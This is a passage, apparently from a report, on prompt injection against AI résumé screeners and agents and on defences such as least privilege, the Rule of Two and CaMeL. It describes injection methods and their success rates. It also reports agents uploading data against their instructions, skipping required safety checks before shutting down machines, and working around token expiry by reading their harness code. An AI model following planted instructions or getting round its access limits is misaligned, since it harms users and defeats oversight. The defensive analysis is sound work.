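Even if hidden text would stop giving an advantage once enough applicants used it, honest candidates would be harmed until then. If five of ten applicants used a hidden sentence that always worked, the other five would fill the bottom five places, and each would have a strong reason to start using it too. Real applicant pools are also far from the point where most applicants use hidden text. At a rate of 1%, a group of ten applicants has less than a 10% chance of containing even one résumé with hidden text, so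 anyone who uses it is likely to be the only one.

The size of the effect in real hiring is uncertain. The experiment covered one job, two inexpensive models and two short sentences, and the candidates differed only in years of experience. A recruiter may have hundreds of applicants and use a better model.

### Which kinds of text work

Mu and colleagues tested a wider range of manipulation on 150 pairings of real LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements. They tried hidden keywords, invented work experience, direct instructions and false statements that the job's requirements had been relaxed. They counted a manipulation as successful if the model moved the candidate into a higher category, for example from no match to potential match.

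Pretending to change the job usually worked best, succeeding 97.5% of the time on GPT-4o mini and between 33% and 81% of the time on most of the other models. Hidden keywords usually worked worst, succeeding between 7% and 23% of the time on most models, yet applicants seem to favour them. This may be sensible, because many hiring systems still match keywords before a model reads anything. Zhang and colleagues suggest this as a reason for the popularity of keywords.

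The amount of reasoning a model did before answering strongly affected how easily it could be manipulated. GPT-5 Mini was manipulated in about 95% of attempts on its minimal reasoning setting and in about 21% on its high setting. An employer with thousands of CVs has a financial reason to choose the faster, cheaper setting, and could not tell from the ordinary results that this setting is so easy to manipulate.

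Without manipulation, the models in the study rejected 95% of the candidates whom all three human judges considered unsuitable, but manipulation led them to upgrade 42% of these candidates. The judges agreed unanimously on only 19 such pairings, so the 42% is an average over many attacks and models on very few people.

Those models date from 2025 or earlier. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested three newer models and one from 2025 in a November 2026 audit, using invented résumés for jobs in India. When the system had no protection, three of the four often followed instructions planted in a résumé, at rates of up to about 96%. The fourth, GPT-OSS-120B, stopped following them once the researchers added a warning to treat the résumé only as evidence.

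Stronger measures had mixed results. The researchers replaced every space in the applicant's text with a special symbol so that the model could recognise the text's source throughout. This greatly reduced the attack's success rate against MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The paper's introduction reports a fall from about 96% to below 6%, but its detailed results show that Nemotron-3-Ultra still followed planted instructions. An employer would have to test its own model, because a defence that works for one model can fail for another. The audit also left out the leading closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, some of which resist planted instructions much better in other tests.

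Roy and colleagues found many wrong decisions even without manipulation. When they removed three required qualifications from a résumé, Nemotron-3-Ultra shortlisted it less often for only two of the 14 jobs. When comparing two résumés, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked the stronger one less than half the time if it came first. A candidate can lose to a weaker one because of the order in which the software loaded their résumés. Employers should probably fix this before they buy protection against cheating applicants.

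### Defences that reject honest people

A defence against manipulation can also produce wrong decisions. Mu and colleagues added a rule telling the model to reject anyone who tried to cheat. They also trained a model to recognise instructions that didn't belong in the text it read. They measured how many unmanipulated candidates the model still accepted.

| Defence | Fall in attack success, percentage points | Honest candidates accepted |
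|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.2% |
| Rule against cheating | 10.1 | 33.7% |
| Extra training | 15.4 | 35.9% |
| Both | 26.3 | 26.8% |

With both defences, the model rejected about four in ten of the honest candidates it would otherwise have accepted. The study doesn't show how many of them deserved to be accepted, because it compares the model's decisions with its own earlier ones. The figures also appear to come from one small model, and a better one might reject fewer honest candidates.

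If 10 of 1,000 applicants hide text, the measured rates imply that using both defences would stop roughly two or three of them from getting a better result, while about 190 honest applicants would lose their place among the accepted. In practice, the defences would stop even fewer manipulators, because most hidden text consists of keywords, which rarely work on models anyway.

Checking résumés for text that people can't see harms honest applicants much less. By Zhang and colleagues' figures, the rule-based detector that does this would flag about 13 of 1,000 résumés, about two of them wrongly, and a person could read all 13 in an hour. It also catches hidden keywords, which the general-purpose detectors they tested mostly missed. Two of these found only 5% and 7% of the manipulated résumés, because a hidden list of skills reads just like a visible one. A third found 87% but raised so many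 false alarms that fewer than one in 100 of its flags were correct.

The rule-based detector does not protect against visible text, such as the praise that moved candidates up in the ranking experiment. Countering such praise requires a model that gives less weight to boasts, or a system that first extracts facts such as dates and certificates and ranks candidates on those.

### Does a person make the final choice?

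Employers often reply that AI only advises and a human decides who gets the job. hireEZ says this about its own screening. *AI Prompt Injections*, by the law firm Mintz, calls meaningful human review "the single most important safeguard" against manipulated hiring tools. Human review is a good safeguard if reviewers can recognise bad advice and see the candidates it would exclude.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reviewers recognise bad advice. In the University of Washington experiment, 528 people chose candidates for 16 kinds of job. For each job, they saw four equally qualified men (two white and two who were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic) and one candidate without the right qualifications. They had four minutes to pick three people to interview. They first chose without help, then with recommendations that the researchers had written but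 presented as coming from an AI system. Some of these recommendations were racially biased.

Participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates when they received no recommendations or neutral ones. When the recommendations were biased, participants followed the bias, whichever group it favoured. For high-status jobs, moderately biased recommendations favoured white candidates 74% of the time, and participants did so 75% of the time. When the recommendations were completely one-sided, participants followed them about 90% of the time for high-status jobs and about 85% for low-status ones. Even some participants who thought the recommendations were poor followed them.

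The experiment studied bias and didn't involve prompt injection. A reviewer might more easily notice a manipulated recommendation if it favoured someone plainly unqualified. Participants had little reason to reject the advice, since the four main candidates were equally good and the pattern is mostly visible only over many decisions. They were paid online participants with no stake in the outcome, and a manager who has to work with the new employee may read more carefully.

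On the other hand, manipulation works best when candidates are similar, which is when the participants deferred to the advice. They were also not especially good at spotting an unqualified candidate. The researchers had to discard 15% of the trials because the participant had picked the unqualified candidate, even though the AI never recommended him. Recruiters who screen candidates all day may also check less carefully as requests pile up, a tendency called approval fatigue.

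The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems hiring biases study finds* (2025) reports more hopefully that bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test designed to reveal unconscious associations. In the paper, that figure describes a trend, and none of the direct comparisons behind it was statistically significant, so it is a weak basis for a training programme.

Roy and colleagues examined 2,191 attempts to reverse a decision. Of these, 93 succeeded, and in all 93 the model's justification was also faulty. In one example, the model changed a requirement from unmet to met and explained why it was met, though the résumé had not changed. A faulty justification is almost unavoidable in such cases because no honest reason supports the new decision. A reviewer who reads the explanation instead of the résumé will therefore see a false account of the candidate, written as confidently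 as the true ones.

#### The applicants nobody sees

Human review of a shortlist can catch people who were wrongly included, but even a perfect reviewer can't judge applications they never see. In the ranking example, a recruiter who interviews F may discover that F is no better than the others, or find the hidden sentence and reject F. C still doesn't get an interview unless the recruiter goes back to the full list.

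Surveys probably understate how often applicants are rejected without human review. Wilson and colleagues cite one in which 21% of companies said they do this, and the university presents the other 80% or so as evidence that people usually stay involved. But an employer can truthfully say that its software rejects nobody even if its recruiter opens only the top 30 of 500 applications. A person technically approved the other 470 rejections, but nobody had to decide against those applicants individually.

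To find good candidates whom its system ranked too low, an employer has to read some of the low-ranked applications, preferably a random sample and without seeing the scores. This takes some of the time the software was supposed to save, but a small sample is enough to show whether the system regularly ranks good candidates too low.

### The records that hiring systems hold

Someone who wants applicants' data rather than a job may not need to manipulate a model. In June 2025, the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry examined McHire, the site that most McDonald's franchises in the US use to recruit staff. Applicants talk to Olivia, a chatbot made by Paradox.ai. The researchers first tried prompt injection, without success, according to HotHardware's *Super-Size Security Fail*. They then found a login page for Paradox.ai's staff, where the username and password were both "123456".

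The login belonged to a test account that nobody had used since 2019, according to Claremont Graduate University (2025). Once the researchers had logged in, a second fault let them open other applicants' records, as ThaiCERT's *Over 64 Million McDonald’s Job Applications at Risk Due to Default Password* (2025) explains. Together, the login and this fault exposed about 64 million records. The number of people affected is lower than the 64 million some reports give, because many people apply for more than one job. The researchers showed that outsiders could reach the records, which doesn't mean that criminals copied them.

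The product's AI had just resisted the researchers' attacks, but an ordinary password failure and a missing check left it vulnerable. A buyer who had asked only about prompt injection would not have learned of either flaw. Paradox.ai acknowledged the findings and called the lapse an isolated incident that affected no other customer. Krebs on Security (2025) described this account as too generous, citing recent security breaches involving the company's employees in Vietnam.

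The exposed records included names, email addresses, phone numbers and chat conversations. The hiring chatbot, Olivia, also asks about shift preferences and gives personality tests, according to Computing's *McDonald’s AI hiring bot exposed 64 million applicants’ details*. A fraudster who knows that someone has just applied for a job, and when they can work, could write a convincing message from a fake employer. Applicants can't change personality test results after a leak the way they can change a password, and those who were turned down take on the risk without any benefit. Employers could reduce this risk by deleting the records of people they don't hire.

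### Promotion, pay and dismissal

Much less public information is available about AI in decisions on existing staff. The paper *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) cites a survey by the website Resume Builder titled "Half of Managers Use AI To Determine Who Gets Promoted and Fired". That title could cover anything from asking a chatbot to tidy up an appraisal to letting software choose whom to dismiss, so it gives little indication of how much power these systems have.

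There is even less evidence about security. The manipulation studies described here all concern job applicants, and none reports an attack success rate for a system that decides on promotion, pay or dismissal. Résumé tests are not a sound basis for estimating those rates, because they involve different documents and people.

An AI system that summarises an employee's year could have the same weakness as one that screens applicants, because it might read self-assessments, comments from colleagues and customer complaints, all written by people with an interest in the outcome. An applicant can usually only improve their own score, but a colleague or an angry customer could write text that lowers someone else's. Unlike a recruiter, the employee's manager knows the person being assessed and may find a sudden bad report odd.

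The closest evidence comes from a test by Roy and colleagues that simulated a dishonest insider at a company that was hiring. An ordinary user without the authority to make exceptions asked the system to drop a required qualification and shortlist a candidate. The models complied about 65% of the time when their instructions didn't limit what users could change. Clear rules on who may request exceptions cut this to 6%, and also marking which text came from the user lowered it to about 1%.

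A model shouldn't refuse all such requests, since a company may want a senior manager to be able to waive a requirement. With the rules and marking in place, three of the four models obeyed authorised users every time. But the rules work only if ordinary software, not the model, establishes who is asking, because otherwise the insider can claim to be the senior manager. A system that respects everyone's permissions can also still carry out an unfair order from someone entitled to give it.

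### What EU law requires now

The EU's AI Act treats many AI systems used in employment as high-risk. ActuIA's *HR Tools and Artificial Intelligence* lists recruitment, selection, promotion, contract termination, task allocation and performance monitoring as examples. The Act also refers to decisions that affect the terms of employment, which presumably include pay.

The special duties for these systems don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* identifies the law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 and says it took effect on 27 July 2026. The duties in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act will now apply to employment systems from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

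| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ban on AI that infers workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons | In force since February 2025 |
| Duty to ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, such as a recruitment chatbot | In force since August 2026 |
| Duty of AI providers to mark AI-generated content | In force since 2 December 2026, after a short delay |
| High-risk duties on risk management, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity | Deferred to 2 December 2027 |
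| Duties of employers that use high-risk systems | Deferred to 2 December 2027 |

VdA, a Portuguese law firm, confirms both the delay to the marking duty and the date for high-risk systems. The bans that the Omnibus added took effect on 2 December and concern sexual images, not hiring.

The deferred duties are the most relevant to manipulation. They will require high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their results by exploiting weaknesses, and this description fits applicants who use hidden text. They will also require employers to assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it. The University of Washington evidence suggests that merely having a person approve the recommendations would be a poor way to comply.

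Until then, employers must still follow discrimination law, which applies whether a person or a program rejects the applicant, and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which already restricts significant decisions made solely by automated means. The Omnibus also widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), so some companies that want to test their hiring tools before 2027 now have less reason to say that privacy law prevents it.

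## How deployments restrict what an agent can reach

Companies and users can limit what an agent can do without new laws. They usually start with least privilege, the rule that a person or program gets only the access its task requires. For example, an agent that summarises one team's documents needs to open that team's folder, but it doesn't need access to the payroll folder or permission to delete anything.

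People often grant agents much more access than they need. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber security agencies in five countries wrote together, gives the examples of a calendar bot that can see everybody's meetings instead of only its user's and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. The Vercel employee who clicked "Allow All" for an AI office suite made the same mistake, with real consequences.

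Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to an ordinary program. A programmer knows in advance which files a payroll program will open, but an agent chooses its steps as it goes. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask, among other open questions, how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed".

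### Instructions and limits

A company can restrict an agent by telling the model not to do something or by making the action impossible. An instruction is only more text in the model's context. The model usually follows it, but an attacker's text may override it, and the model may disregard it even without an attack. A limit outside the model works whatever the model outputs. For example, Gmail rejects an agent's request to send an email if the agent's access token doesn't permit sending.

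Microsoft learned from Azure SRE Agent, which investigates faults in companies' cloud systems, that instructions alone may not stop an agent from sending data out. The agent had to interpret a screenshot but had no tool for reading images, so it uploaded the picture to a free text-recognition service it found on the internet. The engineers write that the prompt prohibited this but the network still allowed it. The picture was only a test image, but a customer's screenshot could have ended up on an outside server in the same way. Microsoft now blocks outgoing connections by default, so an upload like this would fail even if the agent tried it.

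Access limits can't stop an agent from misusing a permission it has. In another failure, an agent had permission to shut down virtual machines but was instructed to do so only after five safety checks. During one run, the logging service stopped working after the third check. The agent matched the situation to an earlier one in which a shutdown had been safe, and went ahead. A program that counted the completed checks would have prevented the mistake.

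The Frontier Model Forum calls limits of this kind deterministic, because they produce the same result every time. It contrasts them with probabilistic controls, such as a classifier that flags suspicious text but sometimes misses it. The Forum recommends using both, since deterministic limits alone may make an agent too restricted to be useful.

A deterministic limit can still have a gap, which is there every time. Microsoft's engineers found that an action they had blocked in one tool was still possible through another. They also found that an outside tool's functions could expand without notice after the company had approved it.

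### What each limit stops, and what it costs

The simplest limit on an email agent is to let it read mail but not send it. A manipulated agent then can't write to anybody in its user's name. The user has to send each reply, which removes much of the convenience, and the agent may still leak data through a web search or another connected app. A looser limit lets the agent send mail only to people on a list. Gmail's permission scopes can't do this, so a program between the agent and Gmail has to enforce the list.

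Narrow scopes reduce what both a manipulated agent and a thief with a stolen token can reach. They take some effort to set up, and a task fails when it needs access nobody anticipated. The Frontier Model Forum is interested in adaptive least privilege, which grants each permission when a task needs it and withdraws it as soon as the task is done. The Forum admits that this works poorly for recurring jobs. An agent that updates a calendar from the inbox every morning would need to be granted its permissions again each time.

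Short-lived tokens limit how long a stolen token remains useful, but they don't protect against an attacker who manipulates the agent while its token is valid. They also interrupt long tasks. In an early test at Microsoft, an agent's GitHub token expired as intended partway through a job, but the agent could read the code of the harness that was supposed to control its access. It worked out the login procedure from that code, got a researcher to complete the login, and saved the new tokens for later use.

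A stronger protection lets the agent use a credential without seeing it. In Microsoft's current design, the agent's tools receive a stand-in string instead of the real credential. Every outgoing request passes through a proxy, a program outside the agent's machine that checks the request and then swaps in the real credential. Each stand-in works once, for one operation at one destination. Stealing one is pointless, but a manipulated agent can still misuse the real credential in any way the proxy permits.

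An agent whose own credentials are hidden from it can still see passwords in the material it reads. Microsoft's agent once found a customer's credential in some code. It repeated the credential in its report and stored it in memory with a reminder not to use it, which left the secret in two more places. Microsoft is testing a filter that removes such secrets before they reach the model.

An isolated machine keeps the agent's code away from its user's other files and from the software that enforces its limits. Microsoft gives each agent a small virtual machine with its own kernel, the core of an operating system. It rejected containers, a lighter form of isolation, because they share a kernel with the computer they run on. Virtual machines take longer to start and can hide an agent's activity from security teams.

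Egress control limits where an agent can send data, and is enforced outside the model. The strict form blocks every destination that isn't on an approved list. This would have stopped the screenshot upload, but it also stops an agent from researching hotels on unlisted sites. It is a poor defence against leaks by email, because messages leave through the mail service, which must be on the list for the agent to work. An email agent therefore also needs a limit on who it can send messages to.

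### Claude Cowork and the approved domain

Anthropic's Claude Cowork combines several of these limits. It runs on the user's computer, which holds far more than any one task needs. The code that Claude runs works inside a virtual machine that can access nothing on the computer except a folder the user chooses and Claude's settings folder. The user can make the chosen folder read-only, or allow changes but not deletions. Passwords and keys stay outside the virtual machine, in the computer's credential store, and the virtual machine gets only a session token with a reduced scope.

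Anthropic's engineers chose a fixed boundary because office workers use the product, and most of them can't judge whether a command is dangerous, as programmers often can. Asking them to approve commands would therefore not protect them. A manipulated Claude could still damage everything in the chosen folder. Claude can also reach whatever the user connects. The virtual machine protects the computer, but the safety of a connected Gmail mailbox depends on the connector's permissions.

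Cowork also had a list of approved domains, which included Anthropic's own because Cowork has to contact Anthropic to work. People outside the company reported that a malicious file in the chosen folder could make Claude upload the user's other files to Anthropic under the attacker's credentials. The proxy checked that the files were going to an approved domain, but not which customer's account would receive them. "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated," the engineers write. They don't mention any victims.

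Anthropic added a proxy inside Cowork's virtual machine that inspects traffic to Anthropic's own service. It passes requests that carry the session token issued to that machine and rejects those made with any other credentials. The proxy runs inside the machine, where the machine's token is available, because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's.

Anthropic's engineers now describe each entry on the approved list as a "capability grant", because approving a domain grants every function an agent can reach there. They had previously thought of the list as a set of safe places. Any company that lets an agent contact a file-sharing site also lets it, by default, contact every account on that site, including any that an attacker creates. To prevent this, someone has to list the functions and accounts the agent needs, which is much more work than listing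 domains.

Anthropic had built the failed component itself. The widely used isolation software underneath it did not fail, and the engineers advise other developers to be wary of custom components.

Isolation also caused more ordinary problems. In the first version, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so if the machine failed to start, the user couldn't use the agent at all. Anthropic moved the agent's main loop outside but still runs code inside, a change it says barely affected security. Companies also complained that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, but concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

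### Muse and its gatekeeper

Muse has a harder job because it handles personal accounts and keeps working when its user is away. Meta gives every user a separate virtual machine in the cloud, which holds the agent and the user's data. If something goes wrong on one machine, it should affect only that user.

The same machine has a secure store for credentials. Muse can log in to a site with a stored password, but the model doesn't see the password, even if the user typed it into Muse's browser. For purchases, a payment service can generate a card number that works only once. This is an example of least privilege, since a thief who got the number after the purchase couldn't buy anything with it.

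A second agent called Sentinel, which Meta keeps separate from Muse at the system level, checks what Muse sends to the internet. Sentinel can allow an action, block it or refer it to the user. According to Meta, Muse checks with the user on actions such as sending an email or making a purchase.

Sentinel is rightly kept outside the model that reads strangers' messages, but its decisions are harder than checking a token. A reply that gives a delivery address to a supplier can look identical to one that gives it to a fraudster. Meta's launch announcement doesn't explain how Sentinel distinguishes them, or how much of the decision it leaves to another AI model. If a model makes the decision, it can make mistakes, even if Muse can't get around Sentinel.

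In *Meta Muse*, Cornelißen (2026) recommends checking outgoing traffic outside the agent's machine, where the check is harder to bypass. Microsoft's proxy is outside, whereas Meta put Sentinel and Muse's credential store on the machine they are meant to protect. Cornelißen also reports that in November 2026 the security company NebuSec reached the credential store in a laboratory test and said Meta had fixed the flaws.

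### The Rule of Two

Before Muse existed, Meta had published a simple test for deciding how much an agent should do unsupervised. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties:

- A: the agent can process untrustworthy input.
- B: the agent can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: the agent can change something or communicate externally.

Under Meta's "Agents Rule of Two," an agent should have no more than two of three capabilities in one session: processing untrustworthy inputs, accessing sensitive systems or private data, and changing state or communicating externally. If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to supervise the agent. Meta intends the rule to apply until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

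The Rule of Two builds on Willison's lethal trifecta, but its property C covers making changes as well as sending data out. An agent that reads strangers' messages and can delete files from a private drive therefore breaks the rule even if it can't send anything out.

An inbox agent that reads its user's mail and replies to strangers has all three properties, so the deployment has to remove at least one.

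| Property removed | How | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| A: untrustworthy input | The agent reads only mail from trusted senders | It can't read strangers' messages, so it can't answer them |
| B: private data | The agent sees the new message and public information, but not the mailbox | It can answer questions about opening hours, but not about an order |
| C: acting or communicating | A person approves each reply, or the agent writes only to trusted recipients | With approval it can still answer strangers, but no longer unattended |

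As the table shows, running this agent overnight is risky. Allowing it to reply only to a message's sender would stop it from forwarding anything to a third party, but the sender may be the attacker. Even trusted senders carry some risk, since a colleague may forward a stranger's email or lose control of an account.

Removing access to private data is probably the most underrated option. A shop could use one agent without access to customer records to answer general questions from the public, and another to draft replies about orders for a person to check. Meta also allows an agent to change configuration partway through a task. For example, it could do research on the open web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens private files.

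Meta acknowledges that an agent with only two of the rule's properties can still make mistakes or mislead its user, and that people may approve a warning without reading it. A CV-screening model that only outputs a score can satisfy the rule, but applicants can still manipulate the model.

By this test, Muse has all three properties when it has permission to send email. Meta's rule therefore requires supervision, which Muse provides by checking with the user before it sends. The Frontier Model Forum suggests banning all three together for higher-risk uses. For other uses, it suggests restricting an email agent to trusted senders, part of the inbox or approved recipients.

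### CaMeL: planning before reading

The Rule of Two makes agents safer by removing abilities. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, is meant to let an agent keep all three abilities. The model itself doesn't separate instructions from data, so CaMeL adds that separation in the system around it.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL works. The system uses two models. The planning model sees the user's request and a description of the tools, but never the contents of an email or a file, and writes a short program that sets out every step. The quarantined model reads the untrusted material but has no tools. An ordinary program called an interpreter carries out the plan, records where each piece of data came from, and checks the company's rules before each use of a tool.

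Suppose a user asks the agent to find the notes from Monday's meeting and email a summary to a colleague, Maria.

1. The planning model writes a program that finds the notes, has them summarised, looks up Maria's address in the staff directory and sends her the summary.
2. The interpreter fetches the notes and labels them with their source and with the people who may read them.
3. The quarantined model writes the summary, which inherits the labels.
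4. The interpreter checks a rule that private material may go only to people who can read the original. Maria can open the notes, so the email goes out.

Suppose an attacker has planted an instruction in the notes to forward the user's mailbox to an outsider. The planning model never receives this text. The instruction may completely mislead the quarantined model, but that model can't send anything, and the plan has no step that forwards a mailbox. The attacker can still corrupt the summary, for instance by adding a decision that nobody made at the meeting.

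CaMeL's fixed plan isn't enough by itself. If the user asks the agent to send the summary to everyone named in the notes, an attacker can add an address to the notes, and following the plan would send the summary there too. The interpreter blocks the message because the data's labels show that the outsider isn't allowed to read the original. The labels give CaMeL a record of whose data is behind each action, which an ordinary agent lacks when it becomes a confused deputy.

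#### The cost in completed tasks

AgentDojo is a standard test that gives agents everyday jobs, such as handling email, with and without attacks. *SecureClaw* (2026), a paper that proposes a rival design to CaMeL, reports a run of CaMeL on the full test. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks (about 30%). The paper's own design completed 59 (about 61%), but a few attacks succeeded against it.

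*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which presents a competitor to CaMeL, reports a similar result. With its rules switched on, CaMeL succeeded in 18 of 48 attempts (37.5%), while the competitor succeeded in roughly twice as many. The paper attributes CaMeL's lower success rate to rules so strict that they make many tasks impossible.

Researchers with rival designs produced both results, and the *SecureClaw* team had to adapt CaMeL's software to run the comparison. Peters-Gill and colleagues, who build on CaMeL, describe the loss of usefulness in AgentDojo evaluations as comparatively modest. The actual loss probably depends a lot on the model and on how strict the rules are. Even so, people will switch off an assistant that fails at two-thirds of its tasks, or replace it with a less careful one.

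Some failures are inherent in a design that never lets the text of a message decide what the agent does. A user may reasonably say "do what Anna's email asks", but the planning model can't read the email, so it has nothing to plan from.

Planning ahead is also harder when an agent operates a computer through its screen, because the plan has to allow for whatever might appear. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) found that such plans needed about 41 tool calls on average, compared with about five on AgentDojo, and had about ten times as many branching points.

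When one agent passes work to another, text that the first treated as untrusted can reach the second as if it were the user's request. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that giving every agent its own CaMeL doesn't guarantee a safe system. They fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents separately. In their tests, the attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the fix. Agents completed fewer tasks with the fix, though the drop was smaller for more capable models.

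To add CaMeL to an existing agent, a company would have to rebuild the software that coordinates the agent's tools, according to *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes a system that attaches to existing agents instead. It monitors an agent's actions at the level of the operating system and blocks those that don't fit the user's request. The system preserved about 97% to 98% of ordinary performance, but it stopped only 74% of attacks on average, ranging from 61% to 100% depending on the model.

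*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes a design that may offer a better compromise. It also tracks where data may go, but lets a single model read and act in the usual loop. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL and blocked every attack in the AgentDojo benchmark except one. In that case, the agent booked the right hotel but quoted a planted review, which the benchmark scored as a successful attack.

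### Whose identity should an agent use?

All these limits require a service to identify who is making a request. An agent can use its user's identity or have its own.

Letting an agent borrow its user's access is easy, and the agent can't exceed that user's permissions. But if the agent signs in with the user's password, the service records the agent's actions as the user's. Using a connector's token instead avoids the other drawbacks of sharing a password, but emails the agent sends still go out in the user's name.

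NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by two of the concept paper's authors, rejects shared passwords and argues that agents need their own identifiers and credentials, tied to the identity of the person or system operating them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners agree. They want each agent to have its own cryptographic keys and an entry in a register, and they want services to refuse any unregistered agent.

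An agent with its own identity can create a new problem if it serves many people. For example, a personnel assistant may be able to open every salary record because the head of HR needs it to. A junior employee who has no right to know a colleague's pay could then find it out by asking the assistant. This is another case of the confused deputy problem, and it can happen without a hidden instruction.

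Under Microsoft's approach, an agent may have less authority than the person using it, but never more. Before the model starts work, the system checks the person's role and makes available only the tools, credentials and memory appropriate for that role. The junior employee's session would contain no salary records. Memory is restricted because otherwise a user with few rights could store something in it that later affects an administrator's session.

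The best arrangement is probably for the agent to have its own identity and only part of its user's authority. Records then show that the agent acted and for whom, and an action goes ahead only if both the agent and the user are allowed to take it. Anthropic's engineers consider the question open but suspect the answer will combine a separate identity for the agent with authority delegated by the user. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it may take there.

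Consumers are harder to protect than companies. A shop can't easily tell whether a person or an agent entered a correct password on its website. NIST reports that standards bodies are in the early stages of developing separate logins for agents. It expects people to keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also the easier one, which seems right.

Giving an agent a separate identity doesn't make the model harder to fool. The six agencies describe a hypothetical case in which a purchasing agent has too much access and an attacker uses its trusted identity to change contracts and approve payments.

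### What official guidance recommends

The six agencies' guidance, from May 2026, is the most cautious. It tells organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access and to use them only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". It suggests considering whether a simpler tool would do the job, or whether the job is worth doing at all. It advises organisations that go ahead to start small, use credentials that expire when the job ends, and check permissions at every request instead of once at startup. Agents should stop and ask a person when a situation is uncertain.

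Taken literally, this advice would rule out most of the agents people want, because mailboxes and job applications are sensitive. The agencies wrote for governments, critical infrastructure and industry, so they may not have had personal assistants in mind. An employer that lets an agent read staff email is still not following their advice, but it can adopt most of the individual measures.

NIST is further from final guidance. Its concept paper invited comments until 2 April 2026 and drew more than 600 formal responses, according to a conference listing, Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The project page from NIST's cyber security centre (NCCoE), *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists the project as seeking comments and offers a summary of those received. NIST plans a practical guide with working examples built from commercial products. The project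 covers agents inside organisations and leaves those that individuals use for possible later work, so it won't soon help individuals decide what to connect to Muse.

A NIST paper warns against long-lived keys, broad scopes and shared passwords. Two existing standards would help, but only once the services on both ends support them. One ties a token to the software that received it, so that a thief can't use a stolen copy. The other lets software request much narrower permissions than an ordinary scope allows.

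The Frontier Model Forum's brief of June 2026 assumes that people will give agents sensitive access and focuses on limiting the damage. It recommends running agents on isolated machines, restricting their tools and the data they can send out, and requiring confirmation before serious or irreversible actions. It also suggests testing unfamiliar tools in isolation before using them with real data. The brief often mentions that such measures can make agents harder to use. But because the Forum's members sell agents, they have a commercial reason to play down the need for limits, so their advice not to rely on detecting attacks deserves some weight.

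## Human approval and activity records

An agent's permissions don't show whether its user wants a particular email sent, but the user often knows. Many agents therefore ask for approval before they send a message, delete a file or spend money.

Asking only protects the user under certain conditions:

1. The user sees the real action, such as an email's recipient, text and attachments, and not just the model's description of it.
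2. The user understands what the action will do.
3. The user has time to think.
4. The user can refuse before the action takes effect.

In the Varonis test, an agent sent database passwords to an outside Gmail account. A person who saw that address and those passwords on an approval screen could easily have stopped it. A screen that showed only "reply to your team leader" would have helped much less.

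Claude Code did not meet the fourth condition. The program asks users whether they trust a folder before it starts work there. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let code run before the user had agreed, so answering no came too late to prevent it. The company fixed the flaws by making Claude Code wait for the answer before it processes a project's settings.

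### Approval fatigue

Within weeks of launching Claude Code, Anthropic noticed that users paid less attention to permission prompts as the number of prompts grew. Its usage data showed that users accepted about 93% of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a more recent figure of 97%.

Neither figure is an error rate. Most of the requests were probably harmless, and accepting a harmless request is correct. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a user who made no mistakes would accept 99.9% of all requests, more than real users do. Counting mistakes requires knowing which requests users should have refused.

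Anthropic planted a dangerous command in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Testers refused it about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may explain the decline, but it doesn't explain why most testers accepted the command even when they were fresh. They may not have read or understood it. They also weren't working on their own projects, and people might guard their own files more carefully.

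A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told Claude to stop asking before it runs a certain type of command.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A rejected plan isn't necessarily dangerous, because the user may just prefer a different approach, but the higher rate suggests that people find plans worth reading. An email agent could likewise show its user one list of 40 messages it proposes to delete instead of asking 40 times. The software would then have to prevent the agent from deleting anything not on the list.

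Another remedy is to make most approval prompts unnecessary. Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code that lets it read files and change those in the project folder but blocks network access by default. Claude can do most of its work within these limits without asking, and the number of prompts fell by 84%. Anthropic doesn't report whether users read the remaining prompts more carefully.

Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works. They seem to watch the overall direction of the work instead of checking each step. This suits programming, where a user can often change the code back, but it suits email badly because a message has already been sent by the time anyone interrupts.

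### Letting a model approve

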